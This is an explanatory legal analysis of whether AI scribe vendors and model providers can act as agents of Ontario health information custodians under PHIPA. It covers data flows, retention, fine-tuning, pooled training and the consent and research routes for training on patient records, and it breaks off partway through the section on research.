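# Can AI Vendors and Model Providers Be a Health Custodian's Agent?

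## Custodians, agents and the companies behind a medical AI tool

In Ontario health privacy law, a health information custodian is a person or organization, such as a hospital, a clinic or a physician in private practice, that holds patients' records and is responsible for them. An agent is someone the custodian authorizes to handle those records for the custodian's purposes, not the agent's own. Nurses and billing clerks are common examples, but a company can also be an agent. Custodians now send patient information to companies that sell AI tools, and many of those companies pass it on to others that run the underlying AI models. Some of these companies want to keep the information for a while or train on it. Lawyers and regulators are still working out whether a company that does so can be the custodian's agent.

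AI scribes have made the question pressing. Baker McKenzie's *Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner, describes scribes as software that captures a clinical conversation and generates a note from it. Some products also update the chart or draft referral letters. Canada Health Infoway (2026), the federally funded digital health agency, gave primary care clinicians free one-year licences and counted more than 1.22 million AI-assisted visits in February 2026, up from about 244,000 in June 2025. Free licences surely account for some of that rise, but doctors outside the program use scribes too. *Red tape steals a month of doctors' time every year* (2026), published by the small-business federation CFIB with the Canadian Medical Association, draws on a survey in which 28% of physicians were using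 at least one scribe.

### Why custodians carry the duties

Patients tell doctors about drinking, miscarriages or violent partners because their care would suffer otherwise, but they have no practical way to follow the record afterwards. Legislators have dealt with this by placing duties on the party the patient met. Under Ontario's *Personal Health Information Protection Act, 2004* (PHIPA), a custodian needs either the patient's consent or a specific permission in the Act before it collects, uses or discloses personal health information. It may handle no more information than the purpose reasonably requires, and it must protect what it holds. The custodian keeps these duties when it hires help. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* notes that physicians across Canada are responsible for safeguarding patient data even when they use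 third-party tools, and it lists worry about this responsibility among the reasons family doctors hold back from AI.

A clinic relies on receptionists, a bookkeeper, a company that hosts its records system and perhaps another that shreds its paper. If every handover to one of them counted as a release of records to an outsider, the clinic would need a fresh justification each time. PHIPA avoids this by separating a "use" of information from a "disclosure". To use information is to view, handle or otherwise deal with it. The Government of Ontario's published definition of disclosing information is making it available or releasing it to another custodian or person, and it expressly excludes using the information. Perun, Orr and Dimitriadis explain in *Disclosure of Personal Health Information*, a chapter of a legal textbook on the Act, that a transfer between a custodian and its agent is a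 use by the custodian, not a disclosure.

Whether a vendor is the clinic's agent affects both consent and responsibility. A clinic can generally rely on implied consent when it uses a patient's information to care for that patient. When it discloses the information to someone who is not a custodian, and no exception in the Act applies, the consent must be express. The clinic is responsible for what its agent does with the record, but the recipient of a disclosure holds the information in its own right, subject to the Act's limits on recipients.

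A use and a disclosure can look identical technically. Sending a file over an encrypted connection to a company's server is a use if the company is the clinic's agent and a disclosure if it isn't. A network diagram therefore doesn't show the legal status of a transfer, but it is hard to discuss that status sensibly without one, because AI tools involve more companies and more copies of the data than most clinicians realize.

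### One visit, from microphone to chart

Suppose a family clinic in Ontario has bought an AI scribe from a fairly small software company, the AI vendor. The scribe runs on a large language model that belongs to another company, the model provider. A woman comes in about a cough and her blood pressure pills, and her husband sits beside her. The doctor asks whether they mind the scribe, they agree, and the doctor taps a button on a phone.

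For the next twelve minutes, the phone's microphone picks up everything anyone in the room says. *PIPA and AI scribes*, a guide for private clinics from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC), says that a recording includes stray personal details a clinician would leave out of handwritten notes. It says a recording also captures accent, pitch and cadence, which can identify the speaker and support guesses about age or emotional state. The husband's voice is on the recording too, along with his remark about losing his job. Depending on how the vendor built the app, the phone either streams the sound as it arrives or saves a file and uploads it later.

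The audio then goes to the vendor's server. Small software companies tend to rent their servers from a cloud host, and in that case a fourth company has the data on its disks. A speech-recognition program turns the audio into a written transcript. Some vendors run this program themselves and others send the audio to a specialist firm. Either way, the conversation now exists as both a recording and a transcript, plus duplicates of each if the system makes automatic backups.

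Next, the vendor's software combines the transcript with instructions for the language model (use these headings, leave out the small talk) and sometimes with material from the chart, such as the medication list. It sends all of this to the model provider's API, an internet address through which one company's programs submit text to another company's model and get text back. The provider's systems generate a draft note, return it, and may log both the transcript and the draft. A vendor can also run a downloadable model on its own machines, without sending the transcript to a separate model provider, and some large companies are both vendor and model provider.

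The draft appears on the doctor's screen. The doctor corrects a dose, deletes a sentence the model made up and signs the note, which goes into the patient's chart in the clinic's electronic medical record. Doctors routinely make such corrections. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Auditor General of Ontario, reports that when the province tested AI scribes for a list of approved suppliers, evaluators found fabricated content in the notes from 9 of the 20 vendors that made the list. A vendor that keeps both the draft and the signed version has an example of the model's mistake paired with the right answer, which is more useful to it than either version alone.

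| Place | Who runs it | Copies that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or computer in the room | Clinic | Audio file awaiting upload |
| Vendor's server | Vendor, often on a cloud host's machines | Audio, transcript, draft, signed note, backups |
| Model provider's interface | Model provider | Log of the request and the draft |
| Patient chart | Clinic, often through a records supplier | Signed note |

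Retention means how long each party keeps its copy. The chart has to be kept for years, while the other copies are by-products. The law firm BLG compared the guidance in three provinces and reports that the usual expectation is now to keep the clinician-reviewed note and delete the audio and transcript behind it (BLG's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines*). The clinic cannot easily check that this happens, since it sees only the first and last rows of the table for itself. The province's purchasing agency also had limited evidence of how vendors handled data. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the agency relied on the vendors' own statements that they processed and stored data in Canada, and that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no third-party security audit or certification.

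### Weights, inference and training

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on an enormous, general body of text and that many other companies use to build products. The vendor in the example pays to send text through a model that another company made.

Stored on disk, the model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program for combining them with an input. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. Write *x* for the transcript, *w* for the weights and *y* for the draft note:

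*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*)

Generating the note from the transcript does not change *w*. If every company in the chain then erased its copies of *x* and *y*, no information about the patient would remain outside the chart.

Training changes *w*. The training software gives the model an example, measures how far the model's prediction was from the real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

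new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the error on *x*, with respect to *w*)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over many examples. Training differs from inference because the new weights depend on *x*. Any one record usually changes the weights very slightly, with the change spread across all of them, and an engineer could not open the file and find the patient. Yet researchers have sometimes recovered particular training examples from a finished model, an effect known as memorization.

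Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, but it starts from an existing model and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an AI scribe, these might be several thousand transcripts, each paired with the note the doctor signed. The result can be a full new set of weights or a small add-on file that the software loads on top of the unchanged original. If the model provider does the fine-tuning, the new weights are normally stored on the provider's machines, even if only one customer can use them. Fine-tuning also requires a stock of saved records, so records needed for training can't be deleted beforehand.

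A log is a stored file of the model's inputs and outputs, and logging does not change the model's weights. Logs are a more obvious day-to-day privacy risk than training because an employee can open an entry and read it. Deleting a log entry removes that copy, but deleting a training file does not change weights the company has already adjusted.

Marketing language tends to blur these differences. A scribe that "learns your style" may be fine-tuning a model, or it may just save a doctor's preferred headings and add them to each request, with no training. The terms of the account can matter as much as the technology. Ontario government staff may use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and signing in with their work accounts turns on a data-protection feature. The chat window would look much the same whether or not they signed in. The Auditor General of Ontario found that staff could bypass the feature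 by opening the tool in another browser without logging in, and warned that the information they entered might then be used to train a language model.

### Five practices

Vendors have reasons to want patient data for longer than the few minutes it takes to process a note. The Ontario Medical Association's *AI in medicine* advises physicians to check contracts because some vendors might want to reuse patient data to improve their tools. OIPC BC lists other ways a vendor may use data for its own purposes, including quality assurance, new products, marketing and sale to third parties. There are five main possibilities for the clinic, the vendor and the model provider in the example.

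1. Process and delete. The two companies turn the recording into a note, return it, and erase the audio, transcript and draft at once or as soon as the doctor signs. No weights change.

2. Keep logs for a fixed period. The processing is the same, but the vendor or the model provider holds on to inputs and outputs for, say, thirty days. It wants them in order to trace faults, or to catch customers who misuse the model. Software scans the logs, an employee may read an entry that the software flags, and deletion follows at the end of the period.

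3. Fine-tune a model that only this clinic uses. The vendor builds up a store of the clinic's transcripts and signed notes and trains on them. The resulting weights serve this clinic alone, so any improvement stays there unless someone copies the weights or reuses them elsewhere.

4. Fine-tune a shared model on many customers' records. The vendor pools records from hundreds of clinics, trains one model and sells its use to all of them and to later customers. The woman with the cough now contributes, very slightly, to notes at clinics she will never visit. Her own clinic gets a better scribe as well, and the vendor gets a better product to sell.

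5. De-identify the records, then train on them. Someone first removes names, dates and whatever else could point to a patient, and the vendor trains on what is left. That first step means handling the identifiable records, so it matters who performs it and on whose authority.

Regulators recommend the fifth practice's method, de-identification, but distrust the label "de-identified". In their September joint resolution, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2026), Canada's federal, provincial and territorial commissioners urge developers to use de-identified or synthetic data wherever possible. OIPC BC cautions that "de-identified" has no standard definition, and that data vendors describe this way is often still personal information because someone could combine it with other data to identify the patient. Voices are especially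 hard to anonymize.

One product can combine several of these practices. The vendor might delete everything on the day of the visit while the model provider keeps a log of the same transcript for thirty days. Or the vendor might delete the audio, as its sales material promises, but keep the doctors' corrections for training. These practices can also change after the clinic signs up, through a software update or new terms of service. OIPC BC recommends that clinics require vendors to ask permission before updating the software, explain any change in how they handle personal information, and let the clinic refuse it.

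## Ontario's legal test for an agent, applied to AI vendors

A vendor's status depends on the definition of an agent in section 2 of PHIPA. In the Government of Ontario's consolidation for January 1, 2026 onward, an agent is a person that handles personal health information on the custodian's behalf, with its authorization and "for the purposes of the custodian", not the agent's own. The agent need not be able to bind the custodian, be its employee or be paid. Ontario does not seem to have been loosening this test. The January 2026 amendments mostly concern a provincial digital identity service, and section 17, which limits what agents may do, has not changed since June 2016. In 2025, the provincial cabinet reused the definition almost word for word when it needed one for the provincial agency Ontario Health in the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 329/04* (2004), the main regulation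 under the Act.

"Person" includes a partnership, an association or "other entity". A company qualifies, so the scribe vendor and the model provider could each be an agent. The language model could not, however capable it is, because the words next to "other entity" describe groups of people and the rest of the Act would make little sense for a program. An agent has to obey the custodian's conditions and report thefts and losses, and the commissioner can order it to pay a penalty. The software industry calls a program that carries out a task in several steps an "AI agent", but this has no bearing on the legal test. If such a program opens a chart and drafts a referral, the legal question is which company runs it and on whose behalf.

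The custodian's authorization needs no particular form, though a written agreement helps when a dispute arises. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 284* (2025), five hospitals and a family health clinic shared an IT supplier called TransForm. Nobody disputed that TransForm was the agent of all six, and the investigator noted that its agreement with the hospitals described it as their agent whenever it accessed personal health information. A company can therefore be the agent of several custodians at once, including one that, like the clinic, is only a customer. But the decision is a weak precedent for a commercial AI vendor. The hospitals founded TransForm, fund it and put their executives on its board, so its purposes were unlikely to differ much from theirs. Since everyone agreed on its status, the investigator also had no reason to test the definition.

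### Whose purposes

A vendor's wish to make money is loosely a purpose of its own, but it can't disqualify the vendor as an agent, because pay is irrelevant under the definition. It makes more sense to look at why the vendor handles the information. A bookkeeper who opens the ledger to do the clinic's billing is acting for the clinic's purposes, even though the bookkeeper works for wages. If the same bookkeeper copies out patients' addresses to advertise a side business, the bookkeeper is using the information for their own purposes.

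The commissioner's cases about individuals follow this pattern. Mondaq's *First Administrative Monetary Penalties Imposed Under PHIPA* describes a physician with hospital privileges who partly owned a private clinic. The physician ran 146 targeted searches in the hospitals' shared records, accessing the information of up to 831 patients, and then contacted several families to offer circumcisions at the clinic. The commissioner treated the physician as an agent of both organizations, so the physician had used one custodian's records to find business for another. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) considered an employee of a community health centre whose partner had written a magazine article about a child the centre served. The adjudicator found that the employee had used the child's information for purposes unrelated to her duties as an agent, even though the published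 article did not identify the child.

That last detail matters for AI training. A vendor may well be right that its finished model identifies nobody, but that doesn't mean it was allowed to train the model on the records.

In both cases the commissioner's office continued to treat the person as an agent while finding, or examining, a breach. A vendor that trains on records for its own benefit could therefore be described either as an agent that has broken the rules or as never having been an agent for that activity. Section 17(3) favours the first description. It keeps a custodian responsible for information its agents handle whether or not they kept within their limits, which would be pointless if agents lost their status whenever they exceeded those limits. But an employee who snoops is acting against the custodian's wishes. A clinic that signs terms allowing the vendor to train for itself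 has agreed from the start that the vendor will handle records partly for its own purposes, which the definition of an agent excludes. In this situation, the better view is probably that the vendor is not an agent when it trains.

This requires one company to hold different roles for different activities, which Ontario already accepts. Ontario Health's *Privacy Policy* lists six designations the agency holds under PHIPA, including agent, and explains that the applicable requirements may depend on why the agency is handling the information and on its relationship with the custodian. Similarly, a scribe vendor could be the clinic's agent when it drafts the note about the cough and an outsider when it uses the transcript to train a model.

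If the vendor is an agent in breach, the clinic is responsible for an unauthorized use and must notify the patient. If the vendor is an outsider, the clinic itself has made a disclosure, and the stricter consent rule applies.

### What a custodian can let an agent do

Vendors and clinics want vendors to qualify as agents because section 6(1) treats a transfer between a custodian and its agent as a use, and not as a collection by the recipient.

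Under section 17, a custodian may let an agent collect, use, disclose, retain or dispose of information only if the custodian could lawfully do the same itself. The agent's action must also be necessary in the course of its duties and must not break the Act or another law. The custodian can attach conditions, and an agent that ignores them is in breach. The section lists "retain" separately, so a vendor that stores a transcript without ever looking at it still needs permission and a reason connected to its duties.

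A clinic can't solve the training problem just by listing product improvement among the vendor's duties in the contract. An agent's duties come largely from the contract, so training could then be called "necessary" for them, but the clinic can't hand over a power it lacks, and the purposes must still be the clinic's. Whether a clinic has the power to train a model, through the patient's consent or the Act's allowance for improving the quality of care, is a separate question. Even if it does, that would only help a vendor that was exercising the power for the clinic.

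The custodian must also take reasonable steps to ensure that its agents comply with section 17, and the agent must tell the custodian at the first reasonable opportunity about theft, loss or unauthorized use. Agents are also liable themselves. In *PHIPA Decision 109* (2020), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario made an order directly against a former clinic employee whose use and retention of patients' information had contravened section 17. Mondaq's *Why Vendor Contracts Are Not Enough* cites a decision involving off-site storage of records to show that a signed contract does not replace supervision, and advises custodians to treat vendors as extensions of their own privacy arrangements. The Ontario Medical Association suggests getting an annual report from each AI scribe vendor, such as a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's account of a supplier's controls), and checking that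 new features and contract terms still comply. An auditor's report mostly helps with security, so the clinic would probably still have to ask explicitly whether anyone trains AI on its records.

### Suppliers that are not agents

Plenty of companies handle patient records without being anyone's agent. Under section 10(4), a person who supplies goods or services that enable a custodian to handle personal health information electronically must meet the requirements in the regulation. Lawyers call a supplier of such services an electronic service provider. Section 6(1) of the regulation contains the rules for one that is not the custodian's agent, and they apply except where another law requires something different:

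- It must not use the information it can access, except as necessary in the course of providing the services.
- It must not disclose that information.
- It must not give access to its employees, or to anyone acting on its behalf, unless they agree to the same restrictions.

A scribe vendor can turn a transcript into a note and return the note to the clinic despite the ban on disclosure. Under another part of the regulation, giving information back to whoever provided it is not a disclosure, even if the supplier has altered it, so long as it contains no additional identifying information. This exclusion would no longer apply if a shared model reproduced a detail about another clinic's patient in the note.

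The regulation distinguishes this supplier from an agent only by describing it as someone "who is not an agent of the custodian". In the slide deck *Electronic Health Record Systems*, Gray (2023), counsel to Ontario's commissioner, explains that a company supplying electronic services may or may not be an agent, but in either role it acts at the custodian's direction and does not make the decisions about the information. The slides don't bind the commissioner, but they explain why the two sets of rules look so similar. Among IT suppliers, TransForm was an agent, while Outsource IT, which also serves Ontario health care, describes itself as an electronic service provider under section 10(4).

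One plausible distinction is that an agent does part of the custodian's own work with the information, while an electronic service provider supplies the equipment for it. A cloud host storing encrypted files looks like an electronic service provider. A scribe vendor looks more like an agent, because composing a clinical note is the doctor's work. The opposing argument is that the doctor is the note's author because they review and sign it, and the scribe is just an elaborate word processor. Neither position seems clearly wrong. Regulators have begun to address scribes specifically, and DWW's *New Guidance Released on Use of AI Scribes by Health Information Custodians* (2026) summarizes Ontario's January 2026 guidance.

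The custodian can set an agent's permissions and conditions, whereas the regulation fixes the limits for an electronic service provider. Someone who is neither a custodian nor acting as an agent may collect or use another person's health card number only for listed purposes, such as those related to providing that person with publicly funded care. Drafting the patient's note would fit that purpose, but training a commercial model on a transcript that includes the number would be hard to fit within any of the listed purposes. Most privacy offences under the Act require a wilful act, but the offence of misusing a health number does not.

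Section 6(4) of the regulation treats a custodian's use of an electronic service provider roughly as section 6(1) of the Act treats its use of an agent. The custodian is not considered to be making the information available or releasing it, so there is no disclosure, as long as the provider complies with the restrictions in supplying the services. A similar rule applies to goods, so a clinic that returned a leased recording device with patient visits still on it could lose the protection.

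The regulation does not specify what happens when the provider fails to comply. Presumably, the ordinary definition of disclosure applies again. The clinic has made information available to another person who is not a custodian, so without an exception it needed the patient's express consent. Cabinet would have had no need to write section 6(4) if sending data to a supplier were always a use, which counts against the argument that the clinic was only "using" the information because it sent the transcript to get its own note written.

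Whether the clinic's own conduct was lawful may therefore depend on what the vendor does later, out of the clinic's sight. Suppose the vendor uses the transcripts only to serve the clinic for seven months and starts training on them in the eighth. Perhaps only the transfers from the eighth month onward count as disclosures, or perhaps the earlier ones do too, if those transcripts were still on the vendor's server and went into the training set. The wording ("in supplying services") can support either reading. Section 71 bars damages claims over things done in good faith and reasonably in the circumstances. It would give a clinic that chose and checked its vendor carefully some protection from lawsuits, but it would not change a disclosure into a use.

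### When a vendor also runs a network

A health information network provider is a company that enables two or more custodians to disclose personal health information to one another electronically. Gray describes it as a special type of electronic service provider with additional duties. Under the regulation, it may also be an agent. Ontario Health's *Health Information Network Provider Services* lists examples, including a web-based platform that holds patient records.

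Having many customers doesn't make a scribe vendor a network provider. Hundreds of clinics may use the same scribe without exchanging anything, because each sends in its own recordings and gets its own notes back. The vendor could become a network provider if it adds a feature that sends referral letters directly from family doctors to specialists, or if a hospital and its surrounding clinics use one scribe to write into a common record.

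How much it changes depends on the word "primarily". The regulation describes services "provided primarily to custodians to enable" these exchanges, which could mean only that custodians are the main customers. On that reading, even a minor referral feature might count. *Providing Electronic Services to Custodians* (Gray, 2019) instead describes services that "primarily enable" custodians to disclose to one another, which would exclude a scribe with an incidental referral button. The 2023 slides return to the regulation's word order. A vendor with such a feature has reason to be careful.

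The additional duties are considerable. A network provider must:

- tell custodians about unauthorized access, including its own
- give them a plain-language description of the service and its safeguards, and publish it
- keep a record of who accessed or transferred the information and when, as far as is reasonably practical, and supply it on request
- assess the privacy and security risks of the service and give each custodian the results in writing
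- sign a written agreement with each custodian
- ensure that any third party it retains agrees to the necessary restrictions

A clinic would want these things from any AI vendor, but an ordinary electronic service provider owes almost none of them under section 6. Gray's 2019 slides describe an older case in which one hospital was the network provider for a shared hospital record system, but the agreement predated PHIPA and nobody had amended it to say so. The commissioner's office found that everyone in such a system should have a written agreement reflecting their legal roles.

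### From deletion to a model for one clinic

Processing the data and then deleting it fits both roles easily. The clinic needs a record of the visit, and the vendor and model provider keep nothing they could use for another purpose.

Logs are harder to judge because they can serve more than one purpose. A clinic wants its vendor to find out why the software dropped a medication, so keeping transcripts for a couple of weeks for that purpose fits an agent's duties if the clinic permits it. It is also arguably necessary to an electronic service provider's service. Section 6(1) of the regulation restricts a provider's use and disclosure of information. Storing a transcript is probably a use, because "use" under the Act covers handling or otherwise dealing with information, and an employee who reads the transcript is certainly using it. A provider might still argue that it may store transcripts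 without limit, because section 6(1) doesn't mention retention.

Logs kept to catch misuse of the model are more doubtful. The provider would say that it cannot run a lawful service for anyone without watching for abuse, and that a hospital's building contractor also keeps security records without working against the hospital. That argument is reasonable if software does the scanning, few people have access and the logs are deleted quickly. But the clinic did not ask anyone to search its transcripts for criminals, and the provider is largely protecting itself. The useful test is whether the logs are necessary, which the provider will struggle to show if it sells the same service to other customers without them.

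There is a strong argument that fine-tuning a model for one clinic meets the "purposes" element, because the clinic gets notes in its own style with its own abbreviations and nobody else benefits. A vendor that does this on the clinic's instructions looks like an agent, provided the clinic has the power to use its records in this way. For an electronic service provider, the harder question is whether the training is "necessary". Training is part of the service if the clinic bought a customized model, but it is an extra if the clinic bought an ordinary scribe that works well untrained. In either role, the vendor must serve the clinic's purposes for as long as the weights exist. If it keeps the weights after the contract ends, or uses them as the starting point for its next product, it has begun to act for itself.

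Other rules apply to de-identifying records and then training on them. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 175* (2022) dealt with a related practice, the sale of de-identified clinic data.

### Pooling records from many clinics

A vendor that trains one model on all its customers' records combines information from unconnected custodians. Section 7 of the regulation creates exceptions to section 17(2), which confines agents to their duties, and one of them permits a similar kind of pooling. An agent that receives information from a custodian for risk management, error management or quality improvement may use it together with similar information from other custodians for "systemic risk management analysis". The exception covers only the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which provides legal defence to physicians, and the Healthcare Insurance Reciprocal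 of Canada, a liability insurer for health care organizations. Neither may pass one custodian's patient information to another.

These bodies were already agents, and each custodian had given them the information for a purpose that the Act allows. Cabinet still thought they needed an exception before they could combine it. If pooling records needs special permission even for a non-commercial analysis of what goes wrong in hospitals, a software company that wants to pool them to build a product presumably needs permission too, and section 7 includes no such permission.

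Lawyers somewhat distrust this kind of argument because drafters often include provisions simply to remove doubt. But in PHIPA, Ontario's legislators tend to mark such provisions with the words "for greater certainty", as in the one on how many ethics boards must approve a study. Section 7 lists exceptions, and the only other one lets agents make certain disclosures as if they were custodians, for instance to reduce a risk of serious bodily harm or to report to a professional college. Both exceptions appear to permit conduct that a rule would otherwise have forbidden.

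The January 2026 amendments provide a further contrast, because their definition of "digital health identifier activities", which covers Ontario Health's identity service, expressly includes activities to improve the quality or efficacy of the service. When legislators wanted a service operator to use people's information for improvement, they put that in the statute. This is weaker evidence than section 7, because Ontario Health runs the service under its own statutory powers, not as a clinic's agent.

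Vendors can reasonably reply that improving the tool serves the clinic's purposes. A clinic buys a scribe to get accurate notes, and a model trained on several hundred clinics' records will probably write better ones than a model trained on a single clinic's. Other clinics benefit too, but the definition doesn't require that nobody else gain. A medical secretary who learns the job at one practice takes the skill to the next, and no one considers this a misuse of the first practice's records. On this view, section 7 is irrelevant because the two named bodies study the health system as a whole, whereas the vendor gives something back to each contributing clinic.

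The reply shows that the clinic has an interest in the training, but not that the training is done for the clinic's purposes rather than the vendor's. The vendor decides what to train, owns the result, sells it to clinics that contributed nothing and keeps it when the original clinic leaves. It would have the same reason to train if the woman with the cough had visited a clinic that was about to cancel its subscription. Section 17(2) also requires the use to be necessary for the agent's duties to the custodian whose information it is. A clinic can get a good note for its own patient without the vendor using that patient's transcript to improve other patients' notes.

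The shared hospital system example in Gray's 2019 slides supports the same conclusion. The commissioner's office reasoned that when an agent opens its own custodian's information, this is a use, but when the agent opens another custodian's information, the other custodian discloses it and the agent's custodian collects it. Those agents were nurses and clerks reading charts, which is not much like a training run. But if a vendor uses one clinic's transcripts to do its job for a second clinic, it is hard to see why this would not also be a disclosure by the first clinic.

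A vendor that pools identifiable records to train a commercial model for general sale is probably acting outside the roles of both agent and electronic service provider, since the scribe has to work before the pooled training can begin. The inference from section 7 would be weaker for a non-profit that several hospitals owned and that trained a model only for them, at their direction. Even then, the hospitals would do well to ask for an amendment to section 7.

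A vendor that pools data anyway risks regulatory action as well as losing a customer. After a review, the commissioner can order any person to stop using information in contravention of the Act and to dispose of records. Whether such an order covers a trained model depends partly on what counts as a "record". The commissioner can also impose administrative penalties, and one of the two permitted purposes of these penalties is to prevent someone from profiting from a contravention. Gray gives the maximum fines for offences as $1,000,000 for corporations and $200,000 for individuals.

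### The model provider

In the example, the vendor sends the transcript to a model provider that the clinic did not choose and may never have heard of. Can that provider have the custodian's authorization?

A clinic can probably authorize a model provider through the vendor, because the definition of an agent doesn't require a direct contract. A clinic that signs an agreement naming the model provider and stating what it may do with transcripts and when it must delete them has authorized that company in the ordinary sense. A clause allowing the vendor to use "third-party service providers" is much weaker evidence of authorization. Several duties in the Act depend on custodians knowing who their agents are. The custodian must take reasonable steps to keep each agent within the limits of section 17, and its privacy contact person must ensure that all agents are appropriately informed of their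 duties. An agent must also notify the custodian of a loss of health information, but a model provider that sees only the vendor's account doesn't know which clinics to notify.

If the provider is not the clinic's agent, the clinic's permission alone does not allow the vendor to disclose the transcript to the provider. Section 17 lets an agent disclose information with the custodian's permission, but a clinic can permit only what it could do itself, and it would need express consent or an exception to disclose the transcript to a company that isn't a custodian.

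Section 6(1) of the regulation expressly covers people acting on an electronic service provider's behalf and lets them have access if they agree to the service provider's restrictions. Section 17 of the Act has no equivalent for an agent's subcontractors. A vendor that is only an electronic service provider therefore has a clearer legal route to using a model provider than a vendor that is an agent, even though the agent has the closer relationship with the custodian.

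An agent vendor might get around this by treating the model provider as an electronic service provider to the clinic in its own right. The provider would then have to be supplying services "for the purpose of enabling" a custodian to handle information electronically. That description fits a provider with a contract written for health care customers. It fits less well if the provider sells the same interface to game studios and travel companies and doesn't know that a clinic is using it.

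All of these routes depend on the model provider accepting limits on what it does with the data. If it trains on transcripts for its own purposes, it fails as an agent for the same reasons the vendor would, and it also breaks the restrictions on a supplier. This can also affect the clinic. If the vendor is an electronic service provider, section 6(4) protects the clinic only if the vendor complies with section 6(1), and a vendor does not comply if it gives access to a company that never agreed to the restrictions. The clinic's transfer to the vendor may then be a disclosure, even though the clinic and the vendor used the transcript only to make a note.

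The Act would still apply to a model provider outside both roles. In a case about abandoned medical records, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2023) identified the custodian, ordered it and its agent to retrieve the records, and found that section 49(1), which restricts recipients, governed what certain other respondents did with them. The respondents included a property manager and self-storage businesses, which had even less reason than a model provider to expect health privacy law to apply to them.

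Legislators passed section 10.1 of the Act in 2020, but Cabinet has not yet brought it into force. It would require custodians to keep, or have someone keep, an electronic log of who viewed, handled or otherwise dealt with each electronic record, and when. The log would make it easier for clinics to see the whole chain. For now, a clinic that wants to know which model provider received a particular transcript has to ask its vendor.

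## Legal routes for training a model on patient records

An agent can do only what its custodian could lawfully do, so a clinic can have its vendor train a model on patient records only if the clinic could lawfully do so itself. Section 37 of PHIPA lists the ways a custodian may use patient information without consent, and model training is not listed by name. A clinic without consent therefore has to fit the training under a use written for other activities, such as improving care, doing research or altering records to conceal patients' identities.

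Section 30 also bars a custodian from using personal health information, even with consent, if other information will serve the purpose. If a vendor could get the same result from invented conversations, the clinic should not give it real ones.

| Route | Who may act | Main conditions | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk management, s. 37(1)(d) | Custodian, or an agent on its behalf | The custodian's own care and services | Yes, if the model serves that custodian |
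| Express consent, s. 18 | Whoever the patient agreed to | The patient knows the purpose and can refuse | Not when it trains for itself |
| Research, ss. 37(1)(j) and 44 | Custodian, or an outside researcher | Research plan and ethics board approval | Only in the custodian's own research |
| De-identification, s. 37(1)(f) | Custodian, or an agent on its behalf | Security and public notice | Yes, while it de-identifies for the custodian |

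### Improving the clinic's own care

The quality route requires neither consent nor an ethics board. Section 37(1)(d) of the Government of Ontario's current text lets a custodian use patient information for risk management, error management, and improving or maintaining the quality of care or of "any related programs or services of the custodian". Section 37(2) lets the custodian give the information to an agent, who may use it for the same purpose on the custodian's behalf.

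If a clinic notices that its AI scribe keeps omitting medications and asks the vendor to compare last month's drafts with the signed notes, that is error management on any reading. Fine-tuning a model for that clinic alone, on its own corrected notes, goes further but is defensible. Even if a scribe mostly saves the doctor some typing, keeping the chart is at least a service related to care, and a wrong dose in it can hurt someone. The vendor remains an agent in both cases, provided it does nothing else with the transcripts or the model weights.

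Section 39(1)(d) makes it hard to argue that a vendor improves "quality of care" by training a scribe shared by many custodians. A vendor might make that argument because the words "of the custodian" limit the programs and services, while the provision doesn't specify whose quality of care must improve. But section 39(1)(d) lets one custodian disclose information to help another improve its own care only if both have treated the patient. Legislators who set that condition for a hospital and a family doctor are unlikely to have let a software company pool the records of hundreds of clinics that share almost no patients. The regulation's narrow exception for pooling by two named bodies also supports this reading.

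Section 37(1)(e) also lets a custodian use information for "educating agents to provide health care". This does not cover training a model, because a model cannot be an agent and the vendor's engineers are not learning to provide health care.

### Asking the patient

A clinic discloses identifiable records when it lets a vendor use them to train the vendor's own product, and that disclosure requires express consent. Under section 18, the consent must also be knowledgeable, meaning it is reasonable to believe the patient knows the purpose and knows they can refuse. The woman with the cough agreed to have a scribe write up her visit, not to help build a product.

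Vague wording in a privacy policy won't establish patients' implied consent. In PHIPA Decision 175, which concerned clinics that sold de-identified records, the clinics argued that patients had impliedly consented because the privacy policy mentioned "research" and "statistics". The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's investigator rejected this because someone reading the policy would not have known that the clinics might de-identify and sell their information. Patients probably learn even less from a scribe vendor's phrase "to improve our services".

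Consent is also awkward to collect in an examination room. The husband's remark about losing his job is in a record that contains health information, and the Act treats identifying information in such a record as personal health information, so the vendor arguably needs his consent as well as his wife's. A parent usually consents for a young child, and a substitute decision-maker consents for a patient who lacks capacity. Section 24 requires the parent or substitute to consider whether the purpose could be accomplished without the information. A vendor would find that question harder to answer for training than for writing the note.

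A patient can withdraw consent by notifying the clinic, but the withdrawal is not retroactive. The vendor would have to leave the transcript out of its next training run, though the withdrawal would not make a model it had already trained unlawful.

The clinic can't make much money from disclosing personal health information either, because section 35 caps the fee at a prescribed amount or, where there is none, reasonable cost recovery. A clinic that accepted a discount on an AI scribe in return for training rights might be collecting a fee in another form. The section doesn't address discounts, so a careful clinic would avoid the trade.

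Consent can make the training lawful, but it doesn't make the vendor an agent. The patient has agreed that an outsider may have the information, and section 49 limits the outsider to the purpose for which the clinic could disclose it. A vendor that also writes notes as the clinic's agent needs to keep the two activities separate, with different permissions and preferably different copies of the data, because a patient who refuses training should still be able to have the vendor write their notes.

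### Research with an ethics board

Section 44 of PHIPA lets a custodian disclose identifiable records to a researcher without the patient's consent. The researcher must give the custodian a written application, a research plan and a copy of an ethics board's approval, and must sign an agreement accepting the custodian's conditions. *Health Research and Health System Planning and Analysis*, a chapter in a legal guide to PHIPA, notes that a researcher can rely on the patient's consent instead of following these rules.

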